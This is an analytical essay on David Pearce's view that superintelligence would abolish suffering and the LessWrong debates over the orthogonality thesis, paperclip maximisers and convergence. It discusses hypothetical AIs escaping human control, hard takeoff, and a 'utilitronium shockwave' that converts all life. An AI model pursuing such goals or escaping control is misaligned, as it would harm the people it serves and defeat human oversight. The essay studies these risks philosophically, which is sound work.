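Pearce thought these abilities depend on unified conscious experience. He believed brains produce this experience through quantum effects that ordinary digital computers cannot reproduce, so he called such computers "zombies" and predicted that they would never be conscious in any significant way. He admitted that few AI researchers would agree and that his argument "isn't decisive".

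Pearce also used this argument against the Institute's scenario of a machine that escapes human control. He argued that a machine that does not understand minds would struggle to predict what people will do, so a rogue AI would be vulnerable to human cunning. He expected humans to merge with AI instead, for instance by connecting their brains to chips that supply factual knowledge on demand.

Pearce's reply is weaker than it looks because a machine might learn to predict people from large amounts of data about their behaviour, without knowing what it is like to be them. He accepted that software can already use such data to predict many things people do, such as catching the same bus every day, but he thought it would fall short where people act on complicated beliefs about each other. He also warned against underestimating the danger from "zombies", because humans could program them for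 their own purposes. He thought it safest to be agnostic about whether robots could ever match humans in most unstructured settings.

### How the forecast has fared

Pearce was less cautious in the June 2012 article, where he responded to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's forecast of human-level AI in 2023, a global "AGI Nanny" in 2026 to guard against catastrophe, and the singularity in 2030. Pearce replied that people who ascribe intelligence to digital computers are projecting human qualities onto them. He asked why a bumblebee could navigate better than the most advanced robot the Pentagon could build.

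There is no AGI Nanny in late 2026, but digital AI has not stayed narrow. The same models write software, prove theorems and discuss people's motives. Pearce wrote that a digital computer has no mind to improve, but programmers at AI companies now use these models to help build the next ones.

None of this is evidence about whether these models are conscious. It does show that Pearce cannot have been right both that broad intelligence requires unified consciousness and that digital computers cannot have it. Success with proofs and software does not answer his point about the bumblebee, which concerned movement through the physical world.

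Pearce has not changed his mind about consciousness. In the online version of the chapter, last updated in 2016, he called the gene-editing method CRISPR a "gamechanger" but still described digital computers as zombies. Vinding (2021) introduced him as a sceptic about digital sentience in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*. Pearce's forecast about biohackers was for later this century, so it is too early to judge. But its main supposed advantage over the Institute's forecast was that machines would not reach superintelligence first.

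### The response in the Springer volume and on LessWrong

The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh wrote the reply printed after Pearce's chapter. He criticised both Pearce and the believers in superintelligent machines for their faith in a sudden leap that would solve all the hard problems at once. He argued that biohackers would need to simulate a whole human being in a realistic environment to see how an edit would change someone's behaviour. Nourbakhsh called the necessary computer an "Everything Engine" and said nobody knew how to build one.

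The best objection to Pearce's loop is that biohackers would have to wait years for results without the simulator, but with it they would be relying on AI far more powerful than the narrow tools Pearce had in mind. It is hard to see why humans would still determine the pace of progress if such AI existed.

Nourbakhsh also doubted that anyone could test the edits thoroughly. Toyota's engineers had failed to catch a rare fault in the brakes of the Prius, a far simpler system than a human being. He recalled that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligent robots in layers, starting with simple behaviours and adding more complicated ones. Each new layer caused errors in the ones beneath it, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. Pearce had conceded that the complications would multiply, but a biohacker has more to lose than a roboticist, who can switch off a faulty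 robot and start again.

His last objection was that if everyone were permanently and profoundly happy, happiness would become a "drudgery". This is less convincing, because people would still have better and worse days with gradients of bliss, and the unusually happy people Pearce took as his model don't seem to find their lives a chore.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a blog review of the whole collection, Bayesian Investor found the papers "of widely varying quality". Several read like cautious versions of LessWrong, while others came from a completely different worldview. The reviewer's favourite was a chapter in which Richard Loosemore and Goertzel argued that nothing was likely to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion.

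LessWrong users had discussed an earlier version of Pearce's essay before the book came out. One commenter objected that digital minds need not be zombies and need not run on serial computers. Pearce partly answers this in the chapter by extending his argument to neural networks that run on ordinary hardware. Another commenter complained that he had confused an explosion of intelligence with the separate idea of a "horizon" beyond which nobody can predict the future. In the printed chapter, Pearce calls the horizon metaphor "potentially misleading".

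Pearce, who was helping to write the book's introduction, joined the discussion. He worried that casual readers would not realise how radically Kurzweil and the Institute disagreed, and asked whether Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had ever debated each other. A commenter replied that he knew of no such debate.

### Would a full-spectrum superintelligence be kind?

Pearce still had to explain why enhanced humans would care about anyone else's suffering. He began with the obvious counterexample of sociopaths who do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but "just don't care."

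Pearce replied that sociopaths know about suffering only in a limited sense. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition, may feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. Pearce imagined a superintelligence with a much more powerful version of this ability, which would understand everyone's feelings better than they do. It would act to stop every pain it could reach, just as you pull your own hand out of a fire. He argued that if it thought your agony didn't matter, it would have failed to represent that agony properly, and so would not be fully intelligent.

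This is a much stronger version of the choice claim than Pearce's 2007 one, which relied only on people being slightly kind when kindness took little effort. He now also argued that a mind with complete understanding could not be indifferent. He did not extend this argument to digital machines. He thought a digital superintelligence could be programmed to fill the world with bliss or misery without knowing or caring which it was doing.

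One difficulty is that feeling someone's pain does not guarantee that you will help them. In the London talk, Pearce quoted Alice, a woman with mirror-touch synaesthesia who could not bear to look at bloodthirsty films and could not understand how people enjoy them. Looking away is a natural response to shared pain, but it does not help the person who is suffering. A superintelligence might likewise arrange its life so that it rarely encountered suffering.

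The other difficulty is that Pearce defined "full-spectrum superintelligence" to include the ability to understand and weigh every point of view, so it is not surprising that such a being would be benevolent. Gene editing might instead produce people who are brilliant at science, feel wonderful and care mainly about their friends. Pearce would say that they were not yet fully intelligent, but they could still run the world, and he gave no strong reason to think they would want to become so.

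### The utilitronium shockwave

Even a superintelligence that wanted the best for everyone might replace us. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and many of them think it doesn't matter who has it or when. Suppose the matter in a person's body supports one unit of happiness, but would support a million if it were reorganised to produce nothing but bliss. Matter reorganised this way is called "utilitronium". A machine that strictly followed classical utilitarianism would convert the person, then the rest of the planet, and then every star system it could reach. Pearce calls this expanding wave of conversion a "utilitronium shockwave".

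Pearce wrote in the 2020 essay that a utilitronium shockwave would eliminate all existing life, and presumably any intelligence the machine did not need to spread utilitronium. He had distinguished the shockwave from wireheading in the 2012 chapter, on the grounds that people who wirehead themselves have no wish to convert anyone else, whereas a shockwave would be a deliberate project by an advanced civilisation.

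Pearce noted that people usually consider negative utilitarianism more dangerous than classical utilitarianism, because negative utilitarians might destroy the world to end suffering. But he pointed out that they have no further duties once suffering is gone, whereas classical utilitarians seem obliged to keep converting matter. That is true, but it is reassuring only about a world that has already abolished suffering.

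Muehlhauser and Helm had treated a similar outcome, a machine filling its surroundings with tiny blissful minds, as a failure by its designers. Pearce was less sure that it would be a mistake. In the London talk, he had asked whether a "hug" from a benevolent AI might turn us into utilitronium. In the chapter, he wrote that a full-spectrum superintelligence might turn your matter into "a blissful smart angel" but could not "wantonly hurt you". By this standard, a benevolent machine could end your life as you know it.

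In 2020 he granted that most people would see the shockwave as a perfect example of an unfriendly outcome. But he thought this judgement assumes that each of us is a lasting self who would lose something, and he found that assumption hard to defend. Giving up the assumption does not make the shockwave much more appealing, because a father who doubts he has a lasting self can still want his daughter to grow up, and the machine would convert her too.

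Pearce preferred gradients of bliss to utilitronium. He also criticised Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. He argued that people's values contradict each other, so somebody would have to choose a method for reconciling them, and people would disagree about the method too. And if we want pleasure most, our better-informed selves might ask for utilitronium anyway. That last objection depends on the theory that people mainly want pleasure, which Pearce himself called "simplistic as it stands" in 2012.

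Pearce admitted in the same essay that if an intelligence explosion is as close as some people think, neither Yudkowsky's proposal nor a worldwide change in hedonic set-points is likely to be ready in time. He doubted that it was close because he did not believe digital computers could support the kind of mind it required. If he was wrong about that, his own account gives good reason to fear the result, since the machine would not understand what suffering is or have any reason of its own to care.

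## The LessWrong debates over paperclips and pain, 2012 to 2013

Pearce thought digital computers would never feel anything, so he could doubt that they would become superintelligent without saying what a superintelligent computer would want. People on LessWrong kept asking him to suppose that somebody had built one, and to say whether a machine that understood everything, including pain, would still make paperclips.

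Pearce argued about this in the comments on three LessWrong posts. The first, from May 2012, was a defence of the orthogonality thesis by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The second was a guide to decision theory from early 2013. The third, from 29 April 2013, was Yudkowsky's announcement of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", his report on how fast a self-improving AI might become more capable.

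### Armstrong's case against convergence

Armstrong (2012) wrote *General purpose intelligence* to challenge philosophers who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. He wanted them to argue for that assumption. Like Muehlhauser and Helm, he used "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals. He defended the orthogonality thesis for all goals except those that refer to the agent's own intelligence and those so complicated that they would cripple the agent.

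Armstrong began with agents that have unlimited computing power. Theorists already have designs for such agents that work with any goal. If one of these agents could design a machine that ran in our world and pursued the same goal, then such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies orthogonality therefore has to say that, for some goal, the agent would fail to design the machine, and that a human society would also fail after a million years of trying. One commenter pointed out that the best-known of these designs, AIXI, can only maximise a signal it receives, not a quantity in the outside world such as the number of paperclips. Armstrong thanked the commenter and said he would see what he could rescue.

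For human-level AI, he pointed to the variety of human goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers. He added that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and that an engineer could build the threatened person and the gunman into one machine, which would then work hard at whatever the gunman wanted.

Armstrong defined convergence as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He found this very unlikely, because designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their machine from becoming moral, and convergence implies that they would all fail. He also quoted a joke by Paul Crowley, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

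*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly objects that Armstrong argued only against a needlessly strong form of convergence. Someone could believe that most superintelligences would come to oppose suffering and still accept that a determined, malicious person could build one that did not.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong regular, made a better case for convergence than most of its supporters. He suggested that a mind might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong asked why anyone should believe this of philosophical ability and not, say, mathematical ability. Wei Dai answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that "the ultimate philosopher" might find every goal arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

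Another commenter replied that an agent with a definite goal would gain nothing by giving it up because it is arbitrary, since a paperclip maximiser that did so would make fewer paperclips. Wei Dai accepted much of this but doubted that humans have definite goals. Perhaps evolution almost always produces creatures like us, who can get real goals only through philosophy. If so, his argument is much stronger for our descendants than for a machine whose makers gave it a goal at the start.

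### Heroin and hamburgers

In Armstrong's discussion, Pearce argued that people have many different plans for their lives, but those who try heroin risk ending up with the same one because their brains' opioid pathways are so similar. He thought beings able to rewrite their own genes and control their reward circuits might also converge, though on gradients of bliss, since natural selection would work against a population of addicts. He added that even people who don't believe in objective values can accept that everyone who can feel finds bliss better than despair.

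The heroin example gives some support to the idea that creatures with brains like ours would come to want the same things, but not to the idea that they would become kind. A man who steals from his mother to buy heroin has come to want what other addicts want, and he cares less about her than he used to. We also can't use the example to predict what a machine without opioid pathways would want.

The longest argument began with an example in *Decision Theory FAQ*, by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013). Jane is at a restaurant and cannot tell whether the chef is good enough to cook monkfish. If she wants to avoid the worst possible meal, she should order the hamburger, which will be edible either way. Pearce objected in the comments that Jane was still irrational, because she had ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed.

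Over many comments he extended this objection from Jane to paperclip maximisers. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence knows all the facts.
2. What agony feels like is a fact.
3. Nobody can know what agony feels like and stay unmoved.
4. Nobody's viewpoint is privileged, so a mind that knows about everyone's agony will not give special weight to its own.
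5. So a superintelligence would act to end suffering.

### Knowing everything

The commenter wedrifid denied that a superintelligence would bother to learn all the facts. A paperclip maximiser would study pain only if that led to more paperclips, for instance because it had to outwit humans. Otherwise it would do better to work on faster rockets to reach more raw material. Similarly, a microchip engineer could learn about cubism but has no need to.

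Pearce replied that a machine that does not know what pain feels like is ignorant of a fundamental feature of nature, and so is not superintelligent. He compared it to someone building a perpetual motion machine who "could" grasp the second law of thermodynamics, and who would stop if he did. Wedrifid called this a terrible analogy. It is a poor one, because the inventor is relying on a false belief about physics, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs no false beliefs about pain to make paperclips.

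Pearce accepted that a machine that falls short of his definition could still kill everyone. In the same discussion, he wrote that "narrow" superintelligences might turn cows and humans into paperclips with no insight into what they were doing.

Philosophers later had a similar dispute over the word "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, but that only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving given goals, is compatible with any goal. They conclude that the usual argument for existential risk from AI is invalid. Their objection fails if a machine could escape human control with instrumental intelligence alone.

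Yudkowsky had tried to show in 2013 that instrumental intelligence would be enough. He listed three things that a superintelligence should be able to do:

- It can predict how many paperclips each possible action would lead to.
- It can search for plans that would lead to unusually many paperclips.
- It can work out which possible minds would be good at all of these tasks.

Each of these consists of answering factual questions. If an engineer connects the answers to something that acts on them, the result is a paperclip maximiser. To show that such a machine is impossible, Pearce would have to say that a superintelligence cannot answer the questions, which is awkward because he thinks a superintelligence knows everything. He could say instead that any mind able to answer them would be too disturbed by what it had learned about pain to act on the answers, but then his argument depends entirely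 on what knowledge of pain does to a mind.

### Predicting pain without feeling it

Yudkowsky doubted that there was anything to know about agony beyond what a good predictor would know. In his view, knowing something means being able to narrow down the possible states of the world. He argued that a paperclip maximiser could work out how Pearce's brain represents happiness, how much he wants to be happy and why he writes papers about how hard happiness is to describe. It could do this without being happy or sympathising with him, and nothing he did later would surprise it.

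The commenter whowhowho replied that a machine might predict that a certain stimulus makes an animal scream and still not know that pain hurts. Pearce made the same point about bats, arguing that a scientist who can predict everything a bat does has not learned what echolocation is like for the bat. ArisKatsaris thought they disagreed only about the word "understand". The disagreement seems to go beyond the word, because whether the scientist is missing a fact does not depend on how "understand" is defined. But even if she is missing one, her predictions are no worse, and a machine in her position could plan just as well.

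Yudkowsky then applied Pearce's rule to Pearce himself. He imagined a conscious paperclip maximiser that feels drawn to paperclips as strongly as we feel driven to escape pain. If knowing a feeling means being moved by it, Pearce does not know what it is like to be this creature, because he feels no urge to make paperclips. If Pearce accepts that he is ignorant of the feeling, he is in the same position as the machine that doesn't know about pain. If he says he can understand the creature without sharing its urge, the machine can likewise understand him without sharing his urge to escape pain.

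Pearce told another commenter that he was still thinking about how to reply. Elsewhere he accepted that humans would be partly ignorant if such a feeling existed, and suggested that they could add something to their brains to let them feel it. But he doubted that it could exist, because he could not see how anything could matter to a mind without hedonic tone. When he tried to explain how a mind with both feelings would choose between bliss and paperclips, he gave up and wrote "OK, I'm floundering here." A commenter called CCC answered that the choice would depend on how strongly the mind valued each. If it valued paperclips a million times more, CCC said, pleasure and pain would hardly affect what it did.

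A machine may be unable to predict pain perfectly without some of that pain occurring inside it. Kawoomba argued that an exact simulation of someone in agony would itself be in agony, so part of the machine would suffer. Another user replied that a simplified model can sometimes give the same predictions, but agreed that a paperclip maximiser would quite likely run simulations that feel, since it has no reason to avoid them. If so, it would cause extra suffering just by planning.

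But the suffering part need not influence the machine's plans. As another commenter put it, painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock will not make it swerve to miss someone's head. A more sympathetic commenter separated two questions. One is whether a mind can feel agony without wanting it to stop, as in the philosopher David Lewis's imaginary case of "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but lacks its usual effects. The other is whether complete knowledge of someone's agony requires any part of the knower to feel it.

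Pearce's argument works only if the answers to both questions are favourable and the motivation reaches whatever part of the machine makes its decisions. These things may be inseparable in human brains, but an engineer designing a mind from scratch might be able to separate them.

### Two plans, scored in paperclips

Pearce pictured a paperclip maximiser as a person conditioned to love paperclips, perhaps with electrodes in the brain's reward centres or a promise of virgins in the afterlife. Sarokrae pointed out that this person does not ultimately value paperclips, because the love of them would fade if someone rewired the electrodes or changed the promise. Yudkowsky meant a machine that predicts how many paperclips each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest number.

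Suppose this machine is choosing between two plans. Plan A makes 1,000,000 paperclips and causes 5,000 hours of human agony. Plan B makes 990,000 paperclips and causes 1,000 hours. The machine predicts all four numbers perfectly, but it scores the plans by paperclips alone, so it would choose A however much agony that plan caused.

If one paperclip is worth one point and an engineer makes the machine subtract *w* points for every hour of agony, plan A scores 1,000,000 − 5,000*w* and plan B scores 990,000 − 1,000*w*.

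| Weight on an hour of agony (*w*) | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | A |
| 1 | 995,000 | 989,000 | A |
| 2.5 | 987,500 | 987,500 | Tie |
| 3 | 985,000 | 987,000 | B |

Plan A makes 10,000 more paperclips than plan B and causes 4,000 more hours of agony, so the ranking changes when *w* passes 10,000 ÷ 4,000, or 2.5. A machine with a weight of 1 counts agony against a plan but still chooses plan A. The threshold rises with the difference in paperclips. If plan A made a billion more than plan B, with the same difference in agony, *w* would have to be above 250,000 for the machine to choose plan B.

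Learning more about pain can change the machine's choice only if *w* is already above zero. Suppose *w* is 3 and the machine wrongly estimates that plan A causes 2,000 hours of agony. It gives plan A 994,000 points and chooses it. When it learns that the true figure is 5,000 hours, it switches to plan B. If *w* were zero, the same discovery would not change its choice.

Pearce would object that *w* is not up to the engineer. In his view, a machine that gives agony no weight has not grasped what the hours in its forecast are like. That might rule out a weight of zero, but he also needs the weight to be large, since a mind only slightly disturbed by agony would still choose plan A. He answered that some agony is so bad that anyone who felt it would end the world to stop it. This would be enough if the machine felt everyone's pain at full strength and that pain controlled its choices. But minimising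 pain would then be one of its goals, so it would no longer be the machine Yudkowsky described.

### Psychopaths and joyless wanting

The commenter shminux thought that psychopaths disproved Pearce's claim about motivation. Pearce gave much the same answer as he had about sociopaths in his 2012 chapter. He accepted that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, but denied that this was full understanding. He added that, by his standard, nearly all humans are psychopaths to some degree. Shminux accused him of shifting the goalposts.

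Pearce had not changed his position much, since he had already said that full understanding means sharing the feeling. But his answer makes the claim hard to test, because if anyone unmoved by pain counts as not having understood it, no psychopath could be a counterexample. Another commenter imagined a paperclip enthusiast who is hopeless with machinery but works as a village's therapist, and persuades the villagers to make paperclips by helping them with their personal problems. Doing this would take a lot of insight into other people's minds, which Pearce's view implies the enthusiast does not understand.

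Pearce had better evidence from people's reactions to their own pain. CCC mentioned people who enjoy horror films or seek out pain, and said that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurts but is not disturbing. Pearce replied that nobody enjoys being waterboarded, and that masochists enjoy pain because it releases the brain's own opioids in certain settings. He said the enjoyment stops if the effect of the opioids is removed. Plausibly every human in extreme agony wants it to end, and probably every mouse does too. But humans and mice inherited their pain systems from common ancestors, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds with a different origin.

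Pearce's heroin example also counts against him. Yudkowsky had argued that happiness seems compelling because of how the brain represents its own motivation. Pearce asked whether a mind without motivation could still feel bliss, and cited heroin, which he had heard produces bliss without desire. Yudkowsky, less confident than usual, suggested that heroin still creates a desire to take it again later, and that a mind with no desires at all might not be happy in any sense we would recognise.

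If Pearce is right about heroin, a mind can know exactly what bliss feels like without being moved to act. Agony may be different, as he could argue. But he had also suggested that a paperclip maximiser that discovered bliss might trade all its paperclips for more of it, and the heroin example makes that much less certain.

### Jane, the cow and the ants

Larks replied to Pearce's original complaint about Jane by saying that rationality on LessWrong meant believing true things and getting what you want, and that neither determines what you should want. Caring about cows might be good, Larks said, but Jane could be rational without it.

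Pearce thought Jane did have a false belief, the illusion of being special that he had described in his hot-stove argument. He said a rational agent should correct this illusion and weigh every preference by its strength. Yudkowsky answered that Jane need not believe she is special, since she can know everything about the cow and still choose whatever gets her the most burgers.

In his best reply, Pearce gave the example of Jane, who knows that tomorrow she will strongly prefer not to have a hangover but would rather stay out with her friends tonight. If she keeps drinking, she acts on the weaker preference because it is more vivid, and most people would call that irrational. Pearce asked why this would be any less irrational when the stronger preference belongs to a cow.

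*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a later essay, uses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future except for what happens to him on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. It is hard to call him fully rational, even if he has all his facts right.

These cases do suggest that some preferences are irrational even when they involve no factual mistake. The obvious reply to Pearce is that Jane will still be the same person tomorrow, while the cow is a different being. Pearce anticipated this, pointing out that Jane already cares less about herself in thirty years than about herself tomorrow. He said that a philosopher who doubted that selves last would see less of a difference between her future self and a stranger. But someone who stops believing in a lasting self might care less about their own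 future without caring more about cows. Moreover, a paperclip maximiser does not favour itself, since it would let someone melt it down if that led to more paperclips.

One commenter imagined a "cow-satan" that has lived through every detail of being slaughtered, has studied it for centuries, and still gives the cow's preference no weight. Pearce suspected that the idea was contradictory, like the gods of the world's religions. He may be right, but he did not identify the contradiction, which he would need to do to show that such a mind is impossible.

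Another commenter, notsonewuser, described enjoying burning ants with a magnifying glass, partly because they believed the ants were suffering. They said that no fact would change their mind, and that they did not want their brain rewired to feel empathy for insects. Pearce replied that the brain's opioids had distorted notsonewuser's view of what the ants were going through. He wrote that a father with an electrode in the right place might find it funny to watch his child drown, but would be wrong about what he was seeing.

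Pearce then accepted that "without rewiring your brain, I doubt I can change your mind." He would describe the rewiring as giving notsonewuser missing knowledge, while Yudkowsky would describe it as giving them a new goal. Under either description, if a mind will care about suffering only after an engineer rewires it, a machine's makers can leave that step out.

### Müller's blank slate

Jonatas Müller, whose paper Armstrong had cited as an example of belief in convergence, defended the view in the comments on Armstrong's post. (He is not the Müller who wrote with Cannon.) He asked readers to start with a physical universe that contains no value and to consider what somebody would have to add to it. His argument has five main steps:

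1. If anything at all could be valuable, nothing really would be, because value requires some things to be better than others.
2. So something must stay constant wherever there is genuine value, even if other things vary.
3. Nothing that happens in a wholly unconscious part of the universe matters in itself, so the constant must lie in consciousness, and specifically in good and bad experiences.
4. Preferences vary, but they matter only because they lead to such experiences. He compared people's brains to labyrinths in which different paths end in the same good and bad feelings.
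5. A sufficiently intelligent agent that could change its own values would work this out, and would come to value good experiences.

Müller's account explains how people can want very different things and still have something in common. One woman climbs mountains and another collects stamps, but perhaps both do it for how it feels. Unlike Pearce, Müller needed the agent only to reason correctly about what value is, not to feel anyone else's pain.

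The first step of Müller's argument is already a problem. A scale of value must rank some things above others, but a count of paperclips does that, since a million is more than 990,000. The count is also constant, because the machine uses the same one everywhere. Müller needs a reason why this would not be a genuine scale of value. His third step provides one for readers who already believe that only experience matters, but a paperclip maximiser does not believe that.

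Suppose the machine accepts the argument as far as the fourth step, and so believes that good experiences are truly valuable and paperclips are not. It can change its goals, but it will decide whether to do so using its current goals, and switching to good experiences would mean fewer paperclips. A human who was unsure what to live for might well find Müller's reasoning decisive. That is close to Wei Dai's point, which again applies better to creatures without a definite goal.

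Müller wrote that a superintelligence might in some cases end up working with people who had the wrong ethical outlook. He considered this an important existential risk, which was one reason he had been reluctant to publish much about it. He thought such cases were compatible with convergence, since kidnappers can force an intelligent person to act badly without changing that person's values. This defends his theory, but people would be in as much danger in such cases as if the theory were false.

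### What Pearce conceded

Pearce was less certain about convergence than he sounds in his arguments. In his comment about heroin, he asked whether convergence on a kind of secular heaven was inevitable and answered "I guess not." He wrote that orthogonality was plausible for artificial intelligence if Good and the Singularity Institute were right about the intelligence explosion. He also imagined a well-meaning utilitarian who builds an AI in a box and accidentally sets off a utilitronium shockwave. But he was not convinced that anyone knew enough to rule convergence out.

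In the argument about Jane, Pearce said that the honest answer about posthuman superintelligence was "boring and lame: I don't know." He said he did not trust his own judgement of how likely his predictions were, and would commit only to "greater than one in a million". Yudkowsky doubted that the conversation was achieving anything. He thought Pearce had offered nothing that could persuade someone who did not already believe that certain facts move every mind.

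Pearce made his most important concession in a comment on the announcement of Yudkowsky's report. He proposed treating biological minds, which feel pleasure and pain, separately from hypothetical paperclip maximisers. He still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but he agreed that if such a machine was feasible and even probable, the orthogonality thesis was "most likely true".

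The concession fits his London talk, where he had said that the friendliness of a conventional program was up to its programmers. His argument from the knowledge of pain was therefore a prediction about our descendants, not every machine someone might build.

Commenters disputed even Pearce's prediction that biological minds would tend to phase out suffering unless the circle of beings that people care about began to shrink. One said that the circle was not obviously growing now. Another suspected that people who favour their own point of view would accumulate more resources than those who weigh everyone's interests equally. The second objection is serious because Pearce himself had explained self-centredness as a product of natural selection. Superintelligent people might see through the illusion that their own point of view is special and still lose out to rivals who acted as if it were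 true.

Pearce answered that being better at seeing other points of view makes kind action more likely but does not guarantee it. His example was factory farming, which had kept growing while people became more concerned about animals.

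## Other transhumanists who rejected the Singularity Institute's warnings

Unlike Pearce, most of the Institute's many other critics had not written manifestos about pain. If the hope of ending suffering explains why transhumanists resisted the warnings, these critics should have shared that hope and argued from it. The World Transhumanist Association's member surveys give a rough idea of how common the hope was, but only the critics' own writings can show whether they relied on it.

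### What the Association's members believed

The Association surveyed its members three times. James Hughes, a sociologist who was its executive director, dates the first survey to 2003 in one account and 2004 in another. The second followed in 2005, and the Association released the third in January 2008. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, Hughes (2007) reported that more than 1,100 members answered the first two, and that the respondents roughly matched the membership, 45% of whom lived in the United States.

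One aim of the surveys was to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists, so Hughes listed the ten with the most agreement. Four of them appear below. The results on social change and coexistence come from *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), which does not give the number of respondents. The result on democracy comes from *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010).

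| Survey | What members were asked to agree with | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Openness to new technology will serve us better than trying to ban it | 94% |
| 2005 | It would be good if people could become many times more intelligent | 92% |
| 2005 | My ethical code advocates "the well-being of all sentient beings", including animals and artificial minds | 81% |
| 2005 | I would consider moving my mind to a computer if I could not otherwise go on as a conscious person | 78% |
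| 2005 and 2007 | Multi-party democracy with civil liberties is the best existing political system | About two-thirds |
| 2007 | New technologies will cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" | Almost a third |
| 2007 | Humans and posthumans will be able to live together in one society | 46% |

The third statement comes closest to abolitionism, but its wording follows the Transhumanist Declaration, which does not commit anyone to abolishing suffering. In the same paper, Hughes wrote that the abolitionist project was "by no means held by all transhumanists". Many of them worried that people engineered to be content would believe nothing in the world needed correcting.

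Reynolds, a critic of transhumanism, took "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous and accused members of promoting technologies they expected to do great harm. Some respondents may have meant only that the change would be enormous. He also inferred from the 46% figure that a majority foresaw conflict between humans and posthumans, but some of the others may have been unsure.

Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, described a later survey of readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank he and Bostrom had founded. He gave no sample size. Almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and "singularitarianism", the expectation that greater-than-human intelligence will transform the world. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. The question about abrupt, cataclysmic change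 now included the date 2050, and 52% of the singularitarians agreed, compared with 31% of other respondents. Hughes concluded that it was unclear what the singularitarians had in mind, or even whether they all thought the event would be good.

In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) was pleased that only 6% of IEET's readers appeared to think, in an online poll, that the singularity was certain to happen before 2050. A reader then pointed out that he had misread the percentages, because the poll's software compared the support for each statement with the support for the others. If every reader had ticked all of ten statements, each might have scored only 10%.

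Everyone who answered these surveys had joined a transhumanist organisation or read its website, and chose to respond. With more than a thousand respondents, the surveys can show that a view was common among active members, but not how common it was among transhumanists in general, because people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. The published results also do not link views on suffering to views on AI risk. Testing that link would have required asking members both whether intelligence would end suffering and whether the Institute was right, then comparing their answers.

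Since 81% of members shared a concern for all sentient beings, that concern probably does little to explain why some members accepted the warnings and others did not.

### Ben Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010) criticised the Institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* while he was an adviser to it and the chair of Humanity+, as the Association was by then called. He had also held the title of director of research at the Institute while it helped to fund OpenCog, his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. He wrote the essay after commenters on his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone, and one compared it to committing the Holocaust.

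The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI might do this, but he did not think it was likely. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
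2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may quickly come to have little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it, which people in this debate call a "hard takeoff".
4. Unless the machine was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

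He found the first step reasonably plausible and the others much less so. Human values have changed throughout history, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after somebody had built a machine obviously as capable as a very intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress towards that point. He had no firm view on how a hard takeoff would turn out if it began with a machine that seemed friendly.

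His second step slightly misstates the Institute's position. Its researchers compared values to a phone number to warn that a programmer would probably get some digits wrong at the start. Values that have survived for centuries in human brains may still be very hard to write down. Goertzel partly agreed, since he thought human values were too nebulous to turn into mathematics. He concluded that a machine should learn them by interacting with people, and that its safety probably could not be proved. Any such proof would also depend on our present understanding of physics, which may change. He also suspected that a machine with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

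None of these objections concerns suffering. Goertzel does hint in the essay at the claim that a superintelligent machine would end suffering, suggesting that great intelligence may bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe" that would stop a machine from crushing other beings. But he was no more certain of this than of the opposite, and a machine that leaves other beings alone does not necessarily relieve their pain.

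J. Storrs Hall was more confident. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argued that humans have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will likewise develop "hyperhuman morality". He offered this as an alternative to the scenario in which a psychopathic AI suddenly takes over. Muehlhauser and Helm's objection that evidence about humans may not carry over to machines also applies to Hall's argument. His prediction is close to the softer version of the machine claim, but he mainly predicted that machines would be wise and honest, and did not present them as a cure for suffering.

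### The cost of waiting

Goertzel ended his essay with something close to the complaint that the warnings were delaying a cure for suffering. He noted that many people die each day and that many others "are miserable for various reasons". He joked that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma", since AGI would surely help cure diseases and extend life. This is the means claim, applied mainly to illness and death. He did not mention Pearce, hedonic set-points or animals.

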